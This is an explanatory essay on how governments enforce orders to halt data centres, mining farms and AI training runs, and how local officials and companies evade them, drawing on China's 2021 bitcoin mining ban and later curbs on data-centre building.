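# Enforcing national orders to halt large computing projects against local governments, subsidiaries and contractors

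## What a halt order is and who can defeat it

A halt order is an official instruction to pause or end the building or running of a named project or class of projects. Governments have long issued halt orders against mines, power stations and illegal buildings, and they now also issue them against compute projects, a term that covers data centres, cryptocurrency mining farms, clusters of AI chips and large training runs (the weeks or months of computation that produce an AI model). CNA reported that by July 2026 authorities in North America and Europe had frozen or restricted new data centres, mostly over electricity costs, water shortages and land.

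A halt order is easier to issue than to enforce. The addressee (the person, company or authority that the order legally binds) is rarely the one doing the construction. A minister signs the order, and some weeks later a site foreman decides whether work continues. A province, a city, a parent company, its subsidiary and a power utility may all sit between them. Any of these can defeat the order, and several can do so without breaking the law.

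Fallow Lane is a hypothetical half-built data centre on old farmland outside a mid-sized city, designed to draw 100 megawatts (MW). Its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, is a foreign cloud company. A local subsidiary owns the land and holds the permits, a construction firm is building the site, and the city's own utility will supply the power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 MW with roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of AI computing power, so Fallow Lane would hold about 100,000 of them. The whole site would cost about $3 billion, based on cost figures in *Methodology* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry.

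### Buildings, machines and models

An order against Fallow Lane could target its construction, its operation, or an AI model and the training run that produces it.

Halt orders are already familiar in construction. In England and Wales, a local planning authority that suspects a breach of planning control can stop the work at once. Under the statute's provisions on *Temporary stop notices*, the authority must name the activity and give its reasons in writing, and the notice takes effect when the authority posts a copy on the land. The notice lapses after 56 days in England and 28 in Wales, and the authority cannot issue another for the same activity until it has taken some further enforcement action. An order's wording matters a good deal, because it can limit what must stop. Under the Virginia Administrative Code's *Section 114 Stop work orders*, an order covers only the work it identifies,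 and builders may continue any other work that does not conceal it. An order against the foundations at Fallow Lane might therefore allow electricians to keep working in the next hall.

Halting operation is separate from halting construction because data centres open in stages. A freeze on building could leave a finished hall running at full power. Halting that hall means switching off its machines. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart rate it as highly feasible to do this crudely, by disconnecting the site from both its main and its backup power supply, but everything else in the building would lose power too. If the hall also hosts a hospital's records, the hospital could lose access to them, and the ministry would soon receive complaints.

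An order against a model or a training run binds the developer, who may be only a tenant, and doesn't apply to the building. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that compute providers, the firms that rent out computing power, could enforce such an order by restricting a customer's access. Providers could probably use their billing and hardware data to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model for its users) and to add up the computation used. They could not check what data went into the model without access to the customer's code and data. Developers also save a training run's state at intervals, so a copy can resume elsewhere.

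### Following one order down

Suppose the national energy ministry orders all work at Fallow Lane to stop.

The ministry may lack the power to do so. Under many planning systems, only the local authority can stop work on a building site, and only if the builder has broken a rule. Fallow Lane has its permits and has broken no rules. A ministry without the power to stop work can still apply informal pressure, called window guidance in China, by having regulators give instructions to companies or local officials. This is quick, but the instructions are often unpublished, which leaves an inspector at the gate with no published text to point to.

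The province has conflicting orders. When it receives the ministry's letter, it is already working towards a growth target set in the same capital, and it has promised the parent company in writing that the site will open next year. It can obey whichever instruction suits it and cite the other as its excuse.

The city may have the power to stop the work but a financial reason not to use it. Under the English provisions, an authority that issues a notice stopping work covered by planning permission owes compensation for losses directly attributable to the notice. If the same rule applied to Fallow Lane, the city would pay for the ministry's decision out of its own budget.

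Higher officials may not know what the city has agreed to, because developers commonly ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*, a campaigning document, counts 25 localities with such agreements among the 31 in Virginia that have an existing, approved or proposed data centre. Records requests in Louisiana turned up at least 54 agreements signed by elected officials, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). In Pennsylvania, Spotlight PA (2026) found that a state cabinet secretary had signed one too. The Texas Tribune describes county officials who learned of projects too late to try to stop them. A nondisclosure agreement would not normally defeat a ministry's legal demand for documents, but the ministry must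 first know that there are documents to demand.

Finding the parent company can take years. Quartz (2026) lists the usual ways of hiding it: shell companies, secrecy agreements, options on land, and intermediaries who negotiate for unnamed buyers. Wisconsin Watch (2026) reported that officials in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, worked with two shell companies on a $1 billion data centre. Meta announced its involvement about two years after the project's secrecy agreement. Even if the ministry identifies the parent, the company may be in another country, outside the ministry's jurisdiction.

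Fallow Lane's subsidiary is much easier to reach, since it has a local address and owns the land. But if an order binds only the subsidiary, the parent can move the chip purchase to a sister company that the order doesn't name.

A contractor may not know about a halt order. In Virginia, the building official need only give the order to the owner, the owner's agent or the person doing the work. English law gives a defence to people who did not receive the notice and could not reasonably have known of it. Pinning the order to the gate is a cheap remedy. One municipal code in the eCode360 library treats a posted order as sufficient notice to everyone involved in the work. English prosecutors can also charge a person who causes or permits a breach, so the manager who sent the crew can be liable as well as the crew.

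That leaves the utility, which has signed a connection contract, may have a statutory duty to supply its customers, and earns money from every megawatt-hour it sells. Even a willing utility can cut only the power it supplies, and Fallow Lane has diesel generators on site.

### Why a city or a builder carries on

Money is the most obvious local motive. Sand Springs, Oklahoma, annexed vacant land and can now charge a 2% fee on the electricity that a data centre there uses. The Frontier reported that the city expects the fee to raise $100 million over 25 years, or about $4 million a year. The same fee at Fallow Lane would raise about $1.2 million a year, assuming the site runs full-time and electricity sells for $70 per megawatt-hour. The loss of jobs is more immediate, because most of the work at a data centre is in its construction, and a halt ends that work at once in the mayor's own district.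 Michigan Public's report also describes developers moving from parish to parish for the best deal, so a mayor who enforces a halt strictly may expect the next project to go to a neighbouring area.

Chinese local leaders also have land revenue and promotion to think about. Chen and Kung (2014), in *Political Resource Curse under Authoritarianism*, followed 4,390 county leaders from 1999 to 2008. They found that windfalls from land sales had weakened the promotion system and increased corruption, and that promotion had come to track spending on showy "image" projects as well as economic growth. Their data end long before the AI boom, but a $3 billion data centre with a public opening ceremony would seem to be an image project.

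Builders have a simpler calculation, in which finishing looks better every month because the remaining bill shrinks while the completed site will still earn the same amount. Once the shell of Fallow Lane is up, perhaps $1 billion is gone and about $2 billion is left to spend, mostly on servers. This explains builders' stubbornness better than sunk cost, which people often blame but which an economist would say should not affect the decision. Delivery contracts also push them to finish, because the builder owes penalties for lateness unless the contract excuses a government halt, and the parent has promised computing power to customers by a fixed date.

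Developers can also gain by finishing before the order arrives. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a slow ministry may have to close a working business with staff and customers. Starting early sometimes brings legal protection too. In England, a temporary stop notice cannot prohibit most activities that have gone on for four years without planning permission, although this exemption does not cover building work. But the statute behind these notices requires courts to consider the offender's financial gain when they set a fine, and prosecutors can charge each day of a breach separately.

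### What the centre may command

Whether the ministry can force the city to act depends largely on the constitution. In a unitary state, such as France or China, local authorities hold powers that the national government gave them and can change. The ministry may already have the authority to overrule the city, or it can ask the legislature for a law that makes the city revoke Fallow Lane's permit. In a federal state, the constitution reserves some powers to the states or provinces, but national law can still bind the company directly on subjects that belong to the national government, such as foreign trade. Federal states differ on whether the national government can make state officials enforce its laws. The United States forbids this under the anti-commandeering rule, whereas German states routinely carry out most federal law.

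The power to order a halt is less useful if the central government can't see whether local officials comply. China is a unitary state, but *China's Local Policymakers' Strategic Adaptation to Political Centralization* (2024), from the American think tank FPRI, describes a system that long lacked the "connective tissue" between policy made in Beijing and its enforcement below. Superiors often decided promotions without accurate information. Xi Jinping has since been repurposing institutions to close that gap. Where it remains, Beijing may be unable to tell whether an official has halted a project or only reported halting it.

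### The enforcement layers

An enforcement layer is one independent means of stopping a project. Six come up repeatedly:

- Permits: the authority that licensed the building, its generators or its water can suspend the licence.
- Electricity: the utility or grid operator can refuse a connection or cut one off.
- Chips: exporters and customs officers can keep processors from reaching the site, and cloud firms can keep a customer from using them.
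- Finance: banks and insurers can withhold the next loan payment or the cover that the builder needs.
- Inspection: officials can turn up unannounced and see whether anyone is working.
- Personal liability: prosecutors can charge a director, a site manager or a local official in person.

At Fallow Lane, the city grants the permits and owns the utility, so these two layers of enforcement are not independent. A mayor who wants the project can disable both.

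### Finding out whether the work has stopped

Six weeks after the order, Fallow Lane's subsidiary reports that all work has ceased, which is paper compliance. If work at the site has actually stopped, there is also physical compliance. If the servers are meanwhile running in a warehouse across the river, the result is displacement, meaning that the halted activity continues in another place, under another name or in smaller units.

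Paper evidence is the easiest to collect and the least reliable. *Herding Cats* (Karplus, Shen and Zhang, 2021) ran statistical tests for manipulation on reports that firms filed under a Chinese energy-efficiency programme, and found evidence of deliberate exaggeration in the programme's first phase. Public announcements have the same weakness. On 21 April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares that claim with an image from 3 April, in which even the foundations are unfinished. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but it had a motive to overstate its progress. A builder under a halt order has a motive to understate how much it has built.

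Physically checking whether construction has stopped is fairly easy. Inspectors can visit the site, and analysts can compare satellite images taken over several months, since site clearing, foundations, steel and roofing are all visible from above. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and coarser ones are free.

Satellites are less able to show whether a data centre is operating, because a finished one looks much the same whether it is running or not. Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting the fans on its cooling units, and by its own analysis lands within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For Fallow Lane, that means an estimate between about 70 and 140 MW. But the fan count measures installed equipment, so it can't show whether the equipment is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest watching the site's power draw, learning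 what generators it has, and perhaps using thermal imaging. Generators matter because the utility's meter does not measure power that the site makes for itself. At AI company xAI's Memphis data centre, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines by April 2025, against permits for 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Displacement shows up only if someone checks places the order did not name. *Regulating Conglomerates* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese programme that set energy targets for about a thousand of the largest industrial users. The regulated firms cut energy use by roughly 16% and output by 20%, with no gain in efficiency. The paper uses ownership records to find unregulated firms in the same corporate groups and compares them with similar firms outside those groups. Output at the affiliates rose by about 12%, enough to offset 40% of the regulated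 firms' lost output. Official assessments had tracked only the regulated firms and judged the programme effective. The increase appeared only in affiliates in the same narrow line of business, so the parent's other data centres are a good first lead for an investigator at Fallow Lane.

Chips can also be traced through customs declarations and sales records, though these have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures that tie 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. If each is about as powerful as an H100, that is enough to fill Fallow Lane ten times over.

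Hiding even one of those ten in a single building would be difficult. Aaron Scher and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that very large sites need transmission lines, which anyone can find in public satellite images. It would be easier to use threshold splitting, dividing a project into parts that each fall below the size at which a rule applies. Ten sites of 10 MW would be right at the limit of what satellite searches reliably find, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, which rests on a single analysis. A hundred sites of 1 MW would have the same sort of cooling units as hospitals and supermarkets. Splitting used to make AI training much less effective, because training worked best with all the chips in one place. This disadvantage is shrinking, and Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying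 International Agreements on AI* (2025), list the growing success of training spread over many small clusters among the obstacles to inspection.

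## China's ban on bitcoin mining, 2021 to 2026

Bitcoin mining is easier to split up and hide than almost any other kind of compute project. Miners run specialised machines that repeatedly guess the answer to a numerical puzzle. Whoever finds an answer first adds the next block of transactions to bitcoin's public ledger and earns new coins. Each machine guesses on its own, so a thousand of them work as well in fifty sheds as in one hall. They need cheap electricity and a modest internet connection, and their owner can move them by lorry. The industry measures computing power as hashrate, the number of guesses per second, usually in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

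China tried to stop all bitcoin mining in 2021, when it still had more mining than any other country. Earlier curbs had "failed to gain traction at the local level" (Fortune, 2021). Some local governments had been offering tax breaks and cheap power to attract miners, because the mines brought jobs and raised local GDP figures.

### The provincial orders

On 21 May 2021 the State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee, under Vice Premier Liu He, announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading, citing financial risk. This was the first time China's cabinet had explicitly targeted mining, according to Reuters' *China vows to crack down on bitcoin mining, trading activities* (2021). The provinces were largely left to work out how to shut the mines.

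Inner Mongolia, which held about 8% of the world's bitcoin mining, started early. In February 2021 its officials had drafted plans to close every mine in the region, expecting this to help them meet their mandatory energy targets. In May they opened a platform where the public could report miners, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021), and on 25 May they published draft penalties. Firms that mined or helped miners could lose their business licences and their access to the regional power market. Individuals could be put on a social credit blacklist that would bar them from loans and public transport, the South China Morning Post reported. The planners also proposed that any official who helped miners be reported to anti-corruption investigators, according to Caixin's *Walls Close In on Cryptocurrency Miners in Inner Mongolia* (2021).

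The early order in Xinjiang, the largest mining region, was much narrower. On 9 June the government of Changji prefecture told officials at the Zhundong industrial park to shut down its mines by 2 p.m. that day, according to The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down after China's crackdown* (2021). The park produces its own coal-fired power, as Sixth Tone pointed out, so its administrators had more direct control over the mines' electricity than any grid company. On the same day, neighbouring Qinghai halted all mining in the province.

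Yunnan did not issue the bitcoin mining ban that several outlets reported in June 2021. The outlets had relied on a screenshot of a government notice, and some retracted their stories after deciding that it was fake. Fortune (2021) reported that the province's energy bureau had instead told local authorities to act against mines that bypassed the state grid by buying electricity directly from power stations. A miner in Yunnan that month could reasonably have been unsure whether a halt order existed.

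Sichuan, where miners came for the hydropower, had been lenient until then. On Friday 18 June its planning and energy authorities reversed that policy in an order described in Ye and Feng's *China’s cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop to mining*. The order gave the Sichuan branch of State Grid, the national electricity company, until Sunday to close 26 suspected mining companies. Planning officials would track electricity use and report daily. Every electricity provider had to investigate its customers, cut off any miners at once and report the results by 25 June.

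*Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021) cites Chinese media reports that all the mines in Sichuan lost power at midnight on Sunday. *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (China Daily, 2021) reports that the authorities were to close the 26 projects only after confirming that they were mines, which is hard to reconcile with a two-day deadline. If all the mines did lose power that weekend, some owners were probably cut off before anyone had checked what they were doing.

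Sichuan's method was fast because it needed few people to cooperate. State Grid belongs to the central government and, unlike Fallow Lane's city-owned utility, does not report to a mayor. But it controlled only the electricity carried on its own lines, and Sichuan and Yunnan have many small hydropower stations that can sell electricity to a neighbour without using the main grid.

### The national notice

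The national rules came last. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, and ten other bodies signed a notice on 3 September 2021 and published it three weeks later. It banned new mines and required existing ones to close on a timetable. Much of the notice consists of orders to officials. The central government was to coordinate, provinces were to be responsible for the results, and cities and counties were to carry out the work.

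It also gave those officials a personal reason to comply. Their record in blocking new mines would count when superiors assessed how well they had saved energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

The notice dealt with the gap in Sichuan's method by forbidding power companies, especially small hydropower stations, from supplying mines through the grid or over private lines. China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) also lists an end to tax breaks, a ban on financial services for miners, and higher electricity prices for mines awaiting closure. Banks had to recover existing loans to miners.

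The price rise was probably the weakest of these measures. The national surcharge added 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour to an ordinary price of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 yuan, though provinces could add more. Inner Mongolia charged 1 yuan and Sichuan 2. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* (2022) quotes an estimate that each idle machine cost its owner about 170 yuan a day in lost profit. A machine that draws 3.25 kilowatts uses 78 kilowatt-hours a day, so the national surcharge would have taken about 23 yuan of that profit. Only Sichuan's surcharge, at about 156 yuan a day, would have come close to making mining unprofitable. Surcharges also apply only to mines that the electricity company knows about, so hidden mines pay the normal price.

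The notice ranks below a law, so it did not make mining itself a crime. Courts enforced it indirectly by refusing to uphold miners' contracts. In one case that the Supreme People's Court later published as a model, a company sued the firm hosting its mining machines for 5.3 million yuan after repeated power cuts. The court held that the contract was void because mining wasted energy and so offended public order, and the company got nothing. After another contract case, a Beijing court alerted planning officials in Sichuan to the mines involved, and demolition followed promptly. These rulings made mining riskier even where no inspector came, because miners could no longer rely on the courts if a business partner broke a contract.

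Some state-owned enterprises kept mining after the ban. In November 2021 the NDRC warned them to stop and gave provinces and cities more responsibility for finding those still mining, according to Bloomberg's *China Warns State Firms on Crypto Mining, Mulls Punitive Steps*. The city of Guiyang asked residents to report mines disguised as data centres to claim cheap land and electricity, as well as smaller mines in places such as internet cafés, according to the Global Times.

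Shanghai tried to enforce the ban through parent companies. In June 2022 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization sent data-centre operators an order, *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022). Each operator had to check its own sites and those of its subsidiaries for mining, including mining by customers, and then sign a pledge on behalf of the whole group. Breaking the pledge could mean higher electricity prices and a mark on the company's public credit record. This meant a parent company could not excuse mining by saying that a subsidiary had acted alone. But the operators were inspecting themselves, so a signed pledge did not prove that they had complied.

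### Did the miners stop?

The best-known evidence is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), which updates the centre's map of where mining takes place. China's share of the world's hashrate fell from about 75% in September 2019, when the series begins, to 46% in April 2021, so a large part of the decline came before the ban. China's share was zero in July and August 2021, 22.3% in September and 21.1% in January 2022.

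Cambridge does not take those figures literally, because of how it collects the data. Read that way, they would mean that China switched off every mine in the country for two months and then rebuilt a fifth of the world's industry in a few weeks. A small miner might wait years to win a block alone, so most miners join a pool, which combines its members' guesses and shares out the coins. The pool can see each member's internet address, which usually indicates a country. Cambridge obtains location totals from a few partner pools and uses them to estimate where mining takes place across the whole network.

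For a few dollars a month, a miner can hide its location from a pool by using a virtual private network (VPN), which relays the connection through another country so that the pool records the miner there. Cambridge's map routinely shows about 3% of the world's mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, although the centre knows of no significant mining in either country. The centre thinks that many Chinese miners kept their machines running after the ban but hid behind foreign relays, then switched to relays inside China as they grew more confident. They had a financial reason to switch, because a slow connection can cost a miner the reward for a block.

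Cambridge's numbers support this explanation. Dividing a country's hashrate by its share gives the size of the whole network, about 121 EH/s in August and 137 EH/s in September. The hashrate that appeared to be outside China fell from all 121 EH/s in August to 106 EH/s in September. Either foreign miners switched off an eighth of their machines in a month when the industry was growing quickly, or some of the machines that had looked foreign in August were Chinese. A change in which pools supplied data could explain part of the drop, but hidden Chinese machines seem the more likely explanation for most of it.

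Even so, a great many machines stopped. Anyone can estimate the network's total hashrate from the difficulty of the puzzle and how fast miners solve it, and a VPN affects neither. The total fell to a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, a week after Sichuan cut the power. By late December it was at 194 EH/s, which Cambridge describes as an almost full recovery to the pre-ban level. Estimates for a single day are noisy, but a drop to less than a third of the normal level is too large to be noise. For a few weeks, at least, the ban physically stopped computing on a larger scale than any other halt order has.

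Much of the lost capacity reappeared abroad. Hashrate in the United States rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022. Kazakhstan took in so many miners that it had 18% of the world's hashrate in August 2021, but power shortages later led its government to raise taxes on mining and pursue unregistered miners. The relocation may have worked against one of Beijing's environmental aims. Cambridge cites research suggesting that the ban worsened bitcoin's environmental footprint because some miners left Chinese hydropower for dirtier electricity elsewhere.

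Miners who stayed in China adapted to the way officials were looking for them. According to Cambridge, they mainly used off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites. An industry insider identified only as Bob told the South China Morning Post that miners avoided drawing too much power in any one place so the electricity company would not notice anything strange. This is threshold splitting, with the unwritten threshold being the point at which a meter reading looks odd. These methods appear to have worked well. China's estimated hashrate rose from 30 to about 40 EH/s between September 2021 and January 2022, although its share of the growing network slipped slightly.

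### Xiao Yi and the company in Fuzhou

Some mines were too big to hide from the electricity company and needed the support of a local official. Xiao Yi was the Communist Party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province (not the better-known Fuzhou in Fujian). According to a court statement reported by Xinmei Shen, he broke national rules between 2017 and 2021 by giving local mining firms public money and helping them with capital and electricity. He had become vice-chairman of the province's political advisory body by the time the party removed him in November 2021.

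Jiumu Group Genesis Technology, one of the miners, posed as a big-data and cloud-computing business, a plausible disguise because such businesses also fill buildings with computers. Silicon UK, citing a programme on the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that Xiao told the company to "put up a performance" when officials from elsewhere came to inspect. An inspector is unlikely to ask what the machines are computing when the company is the guide and the city's most powerful official is protecting it. Xiao confessed on the same programme in January 2023, calling himself a "sinner" who had caused his city grave losses.

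He pleaded guilty in December 2022, and in August 2023 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court sentenced him to life in prison. Headlines linked the sentence to bitcoin. Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023) puts the bribes at more than 125 million yuan, or about $17 million. Caixin's *Senior Provincial Official Pleads Guilty to Graft and Flouting Crypto Ban* (2022) reported that he took them between 2008 and 2021 in exchange for favours that included construction contracts and promotions.

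Xiao's life sentence was for bribery. He received six years for abuse of power, the charge that covered his help to the miners, according to ChainCatcher's *Former Vice Chairman of the Jiangxi Provincial Political Consultative Conference, Xiao Yi*, a brief item relaying the state-run China News. The court combined the two terms into a single life sentence and confiscated all his property.

An official deciding whether to shelter a mine therefore has to weigh a six-year sentence and the chance of getting caught. Six years is still a heavy penalty for what many Chinese officials would have called attracting investment. The court also counted help that Xiao had given as early as 2017, four years before the national ban, so other officials who had once courted miners had reason to worry about their own past conduct. But his case is poor evidence of what happens to an honest mayor who quietly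 leaves a mine alone because the city needs the money. Silicon UK describes Xiao as the most senior official punished over mining, and he was corrupt in other ways for over a decade.

### The revival

By 2025 mining in China was widely known. Luxor, an American mining-services company, put China's share of the world's hashrate at about 14% in the last quarter of that year, behind only the United States and Russia. The figure had barely moved since the first quarter, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *China bans yuan stablecoins and RWA tokenization in new crypto regulation* (2026). CryptoQuant, an analytics firm, estimated 15% to 20%. These shares are lower than Cambridge's 21% for January 2022, but the network had since grown to around 1,000 EH/s. A 14% share would be about 140 EH/s, more than three times China's computing power in January 2022. Electricity use will have grown by less,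 since newer machines are more efficient.

Sales figures support the same conclusion and do not depend on internet addresses. A Reuters investigation in November 2025, summarised in Blockhead's *China reclaims position as major bitcoin mining hub despite 2021 ban* (2025), examined the accounts of Canaan, which makes mining machines. China provided 2.8% of Canaan's revenue in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, and a source told Reuters that the share had passed 50% in the second quarter of 2025. Buyers may have shipped some of those machines abroad, but a listed company was openly reporting large sales of mining equipment in a country where mining was banned, and the 2021 campaign had done little to stop the trade. The equivalent at Fallow Lane would be shutting off the power while chip deliveries continued.

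Reuters attributed the revival partly to surplus electricity and to data centres that local governments had overbuilt. Xinjiang can generate more power than its transmission lines can carry to the cities in the east. Electricity that cannot leave the region is worth very little, and miners are well suited to using it because they can set up next to the power station and switch off when supply runs short. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) also cited supply-chain sources who said brokers were sending large batches of machines to Xinjiang, although the public data give no breakdown by region.

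Empty data centres meet a miner's other needs. They already have cooling, a grid connection and an official reason to use a lot of power, and a local government short of tenants has little reason to ask questions. In 2021 Central Banking's *China abandons cryptocurrencies under the PBoC (this time it’s for real)* reported plans for new data centres to compensate provinces for the mining revenue they were about to lose. If some of those buildings later stood empty, they would have been good places to mine.

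The evidence that mining returned is stronger than the evidence about why. Bitcoin's price rose enormously between 2022 and 2025, which would have attracted miners regardless of the state of Xinjiang's grid. Surplus power and spare halls explain more about where miners went, and why local officials might have preferred to ignore them, than about why mining returned.

One crypto executive told Reuters that the revival was an important signal for the market, and Blockhead took his remarks to mean that regional economic interests were softening policy. Any such softening did not extend to the central government. On 6 February 2026 the central bank and seven other authorities issued a new notice on virtual currencies, which put the NDRC in charge of controlling mining, according to U.Today's *China Enacts Fresh Crypto Crackdown* (2026). The notice holds provincial and local authorities responsible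 for any mining that revives in their areas and requires every remaining mine to close. Fakti.bg's *Китай потвърди забраната за транзакции и добив на криптовалути* (2026) reports that the ban also extends to making and selling mining machines, which would now cover the trade shown in Canaan's figures. Most of the other provisions repeat those of 2021, and enforcement still relies on the provinces that had let miners return.

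It is hard to tell whether anything has changed in practice. Crypto Valley Journal reports that a raid in Xinjiang in January 2026 shut down 1.3 gigawatts of mining, thirteen times the capacity of Fallow Lane, and took 400,000 machines offline. That is exactly 3.25 kilowatts per machine, the draw of a common model, so someone may have calculated one figure from the other. A raid of that size would be the largest single halt since Sichuan's, but the report needs better confirmation before anyone relies on it.

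### Kosovo, where the state could not reach the meter

Kosovo's government banned cryptocurrency mining in January 2022, during an energy crisis that had already forced power cuts. Much of the mining was in the Serb-majority municipalities in the north, where most residents reject the government's authority. Households there had not paid for electricity since the war of 1998–99, so electricity, normally a miner's largest cost, was free. The government therefore lacked the means that had worked fastest in Sichuan. A surcharge doesn't deter customers who don't pay their bills, and the national utility had little practical control over who received power in the north. The government instead sent police, who seized hundreds of machines in the first weeks, including many in the northern municipality of Leposavić, so the ban was partly enforced there. But each seizure meant sending officers into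 an area where their presence was politically disputed, and miners who lost their machines could plug in new ones and still get free power.

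## Beijing's curbs on local data-centre building

Reuters linked the return of bitcoin mining partly to data centres that Chinese local governments had overbuilt despite repeated warnings from Beijing. Beijing has never tried to stop data-centre construction altogether, as it did with mining, because it wants much more computing in places it chooses. Compliance is therefore hard to judge, since a new data centre may mean that a county has ignored Beijing or that it is doing what Beijing asked.

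### The hubs

China's planners set out a national network of computing hubs in 2021 and launched it in early 2022 as "Eastern Data, Western Computing". Four of the eight hub regions are near customers, around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four, Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, have cheap power and spare land. Prensa Libre's *China construye grandes centros de datos lejos de Pekín*, which draws on research by the energy analysts BloombergNEF, reports that under the plan eastern cities keep work that cannot tolerate delay, such as autonomous driving, while storage and model training move west.

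*云上方圆（四）*, a legal guide on the website Mondaq, summarises the published rules on location. In 2023 the planners set a target for the hubs to receive at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025. In July 2024 the NDRC and three other bodies added an action plan, which Trivium China's *NDRC tries to rein in low-quality data center builds* presents as an attempt to discipline local governments. Under the plan, new large data centres should go first to designated clusters inside the hubs. A city should plan no more large ones if its existing data centres have been open for at least a year and have filled less than half their racks, the cabinets that hold the servers.

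The 50% rule is close to a standing halt order addressed to cities, but it applies only "in principle". The same action plan also tells local authorities to speed up reviews of AI computing centres that form part of the national AI layout, so a mayor whose city has underused data centres has good reason to describe the next one as an AI centre.

To enforce the curbs, officials need a chance to refuse a project, and the ordinary building procedure barely gives them one. In most of China a developer only has to file a data-centre project with the local planning or industry office, which does not formally approve it. Officials' real chance to block a project is the energy review, according to Mondaq's *算力中心的MaaS服务合规进阶*, because construction cannot start without an official opinion on the project's energy use. Under rules issued in 2023, provincial authorities review any project that uses the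 equivalent of at least 10,000 tonnes of coal a year. At the standard conversion rate that is about 9 MW running continuously, so Fallow Lane would use roughly eleven times the threshold, while twelve separate 8 MW sites would each stay under it.

A province may want a project as much as the city does. In 2025 the NDRC moved the review of large projects to a higher level, leaving local officials less discretion. BloombergNEF's analysts now say large projects need national approval before construction can begin.

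### Instructions without a text

By July 2025 at least 7,000 data centres had licences and economic planners in Beijing wanted to limit further growth, according to Table.Media's *Data centers* (2025). Some projects were moving through approval even though their most expensive component, the chips, might never arrive. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* recounts Bloomberg's analysis that month of investment approvals, tenders and company filings for about 30 data centres planned in China's western deserts. The developers intended to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips, slightly more than Fallow Lane would hold. US export controls restricted access to the chips, and Bloomberg found no evidence that the developers had obtained them.

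Regulators have since relied heavily on window guidance. In one case, The Information's *China Tightens Control Over AI Data Centers* reports, citing two people involved in the conversations, that officials told some of China's leading technology companies to build new data centres in specific places where the authorities could see more of what they were doing, and that companies that built elsewhere would wait longer for licences. The method is effective because officials can delay a licence instead of refusing it. A delay is harder to appeal against, and a developer with customers waiting may find six months of it almost as bad as a refusal.

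When instructions are unpublished, people further down may not know what they cover or whether they exist, as miners in Yunnan found in 2021. Local officials who don't want to comply can say the guidance never reached them, and outsiders have no text against which to measure compliance.

The latest instruction may not exist in the form reported. On 8 July 2026, Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) described rumours that the NDRC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) had circulated guidance limiting the types of data centre that local governments could build. Trivium's interpretation was that Beijing did not want local officials to build without approval. BloombergNEF's account of national approvals fits this, but it could equally describe the energy-review rules of 2025. The July guidance is best treated as a plausible rumour about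 a policy that Beijing was already pursuing in public.

### The chip guidance of November 2025

The best-documented piece of window guidance concerns chips. Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) reported on 5 November that new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. In the preceding weeks, regulators had ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove any foreign chips they had installed, or to cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

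All of this comes from two unnamed sources, who did not identify the regulators responsible and did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in certain provinces. eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* notes that Beijing had not announced the guidance. Beijing may have kept quiet because China and the United States had just paused their trade dispute, and a published ban on American chips would have been awkward.

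The 30% threshold makes sense given when developers spend their money. Suppose Fallow Lane, with its $1 billion shell and $2 billion of servers, were in China, had taken state money and had been designed for Nvidia chips. If regulators measure completion by money spent, at 25% the developer has spent $750 million, nearly all of it on land, concrete and electrical equipment that would also serve Chinese chips. To comply, the developer would have to cancel a chip order, perhaps lose a deposit, and redesign the server halls.

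At 70% completion, the developer has spent $2.1 billion, including $1.1 billion on servers, enough for about 55,000 chips. To comply, it would have to remove working machines and sell them for whatever it could get. The hall would then earn nothing until replacements arrived, which may take a long time because American sanctions have limited production at China's leading chip manufacturers. The developer will fight the order, probably with help from the local government that invested in the project. The regulators therefore demanded immediate compliance only where it would cost little, and kept their options open for other projects.

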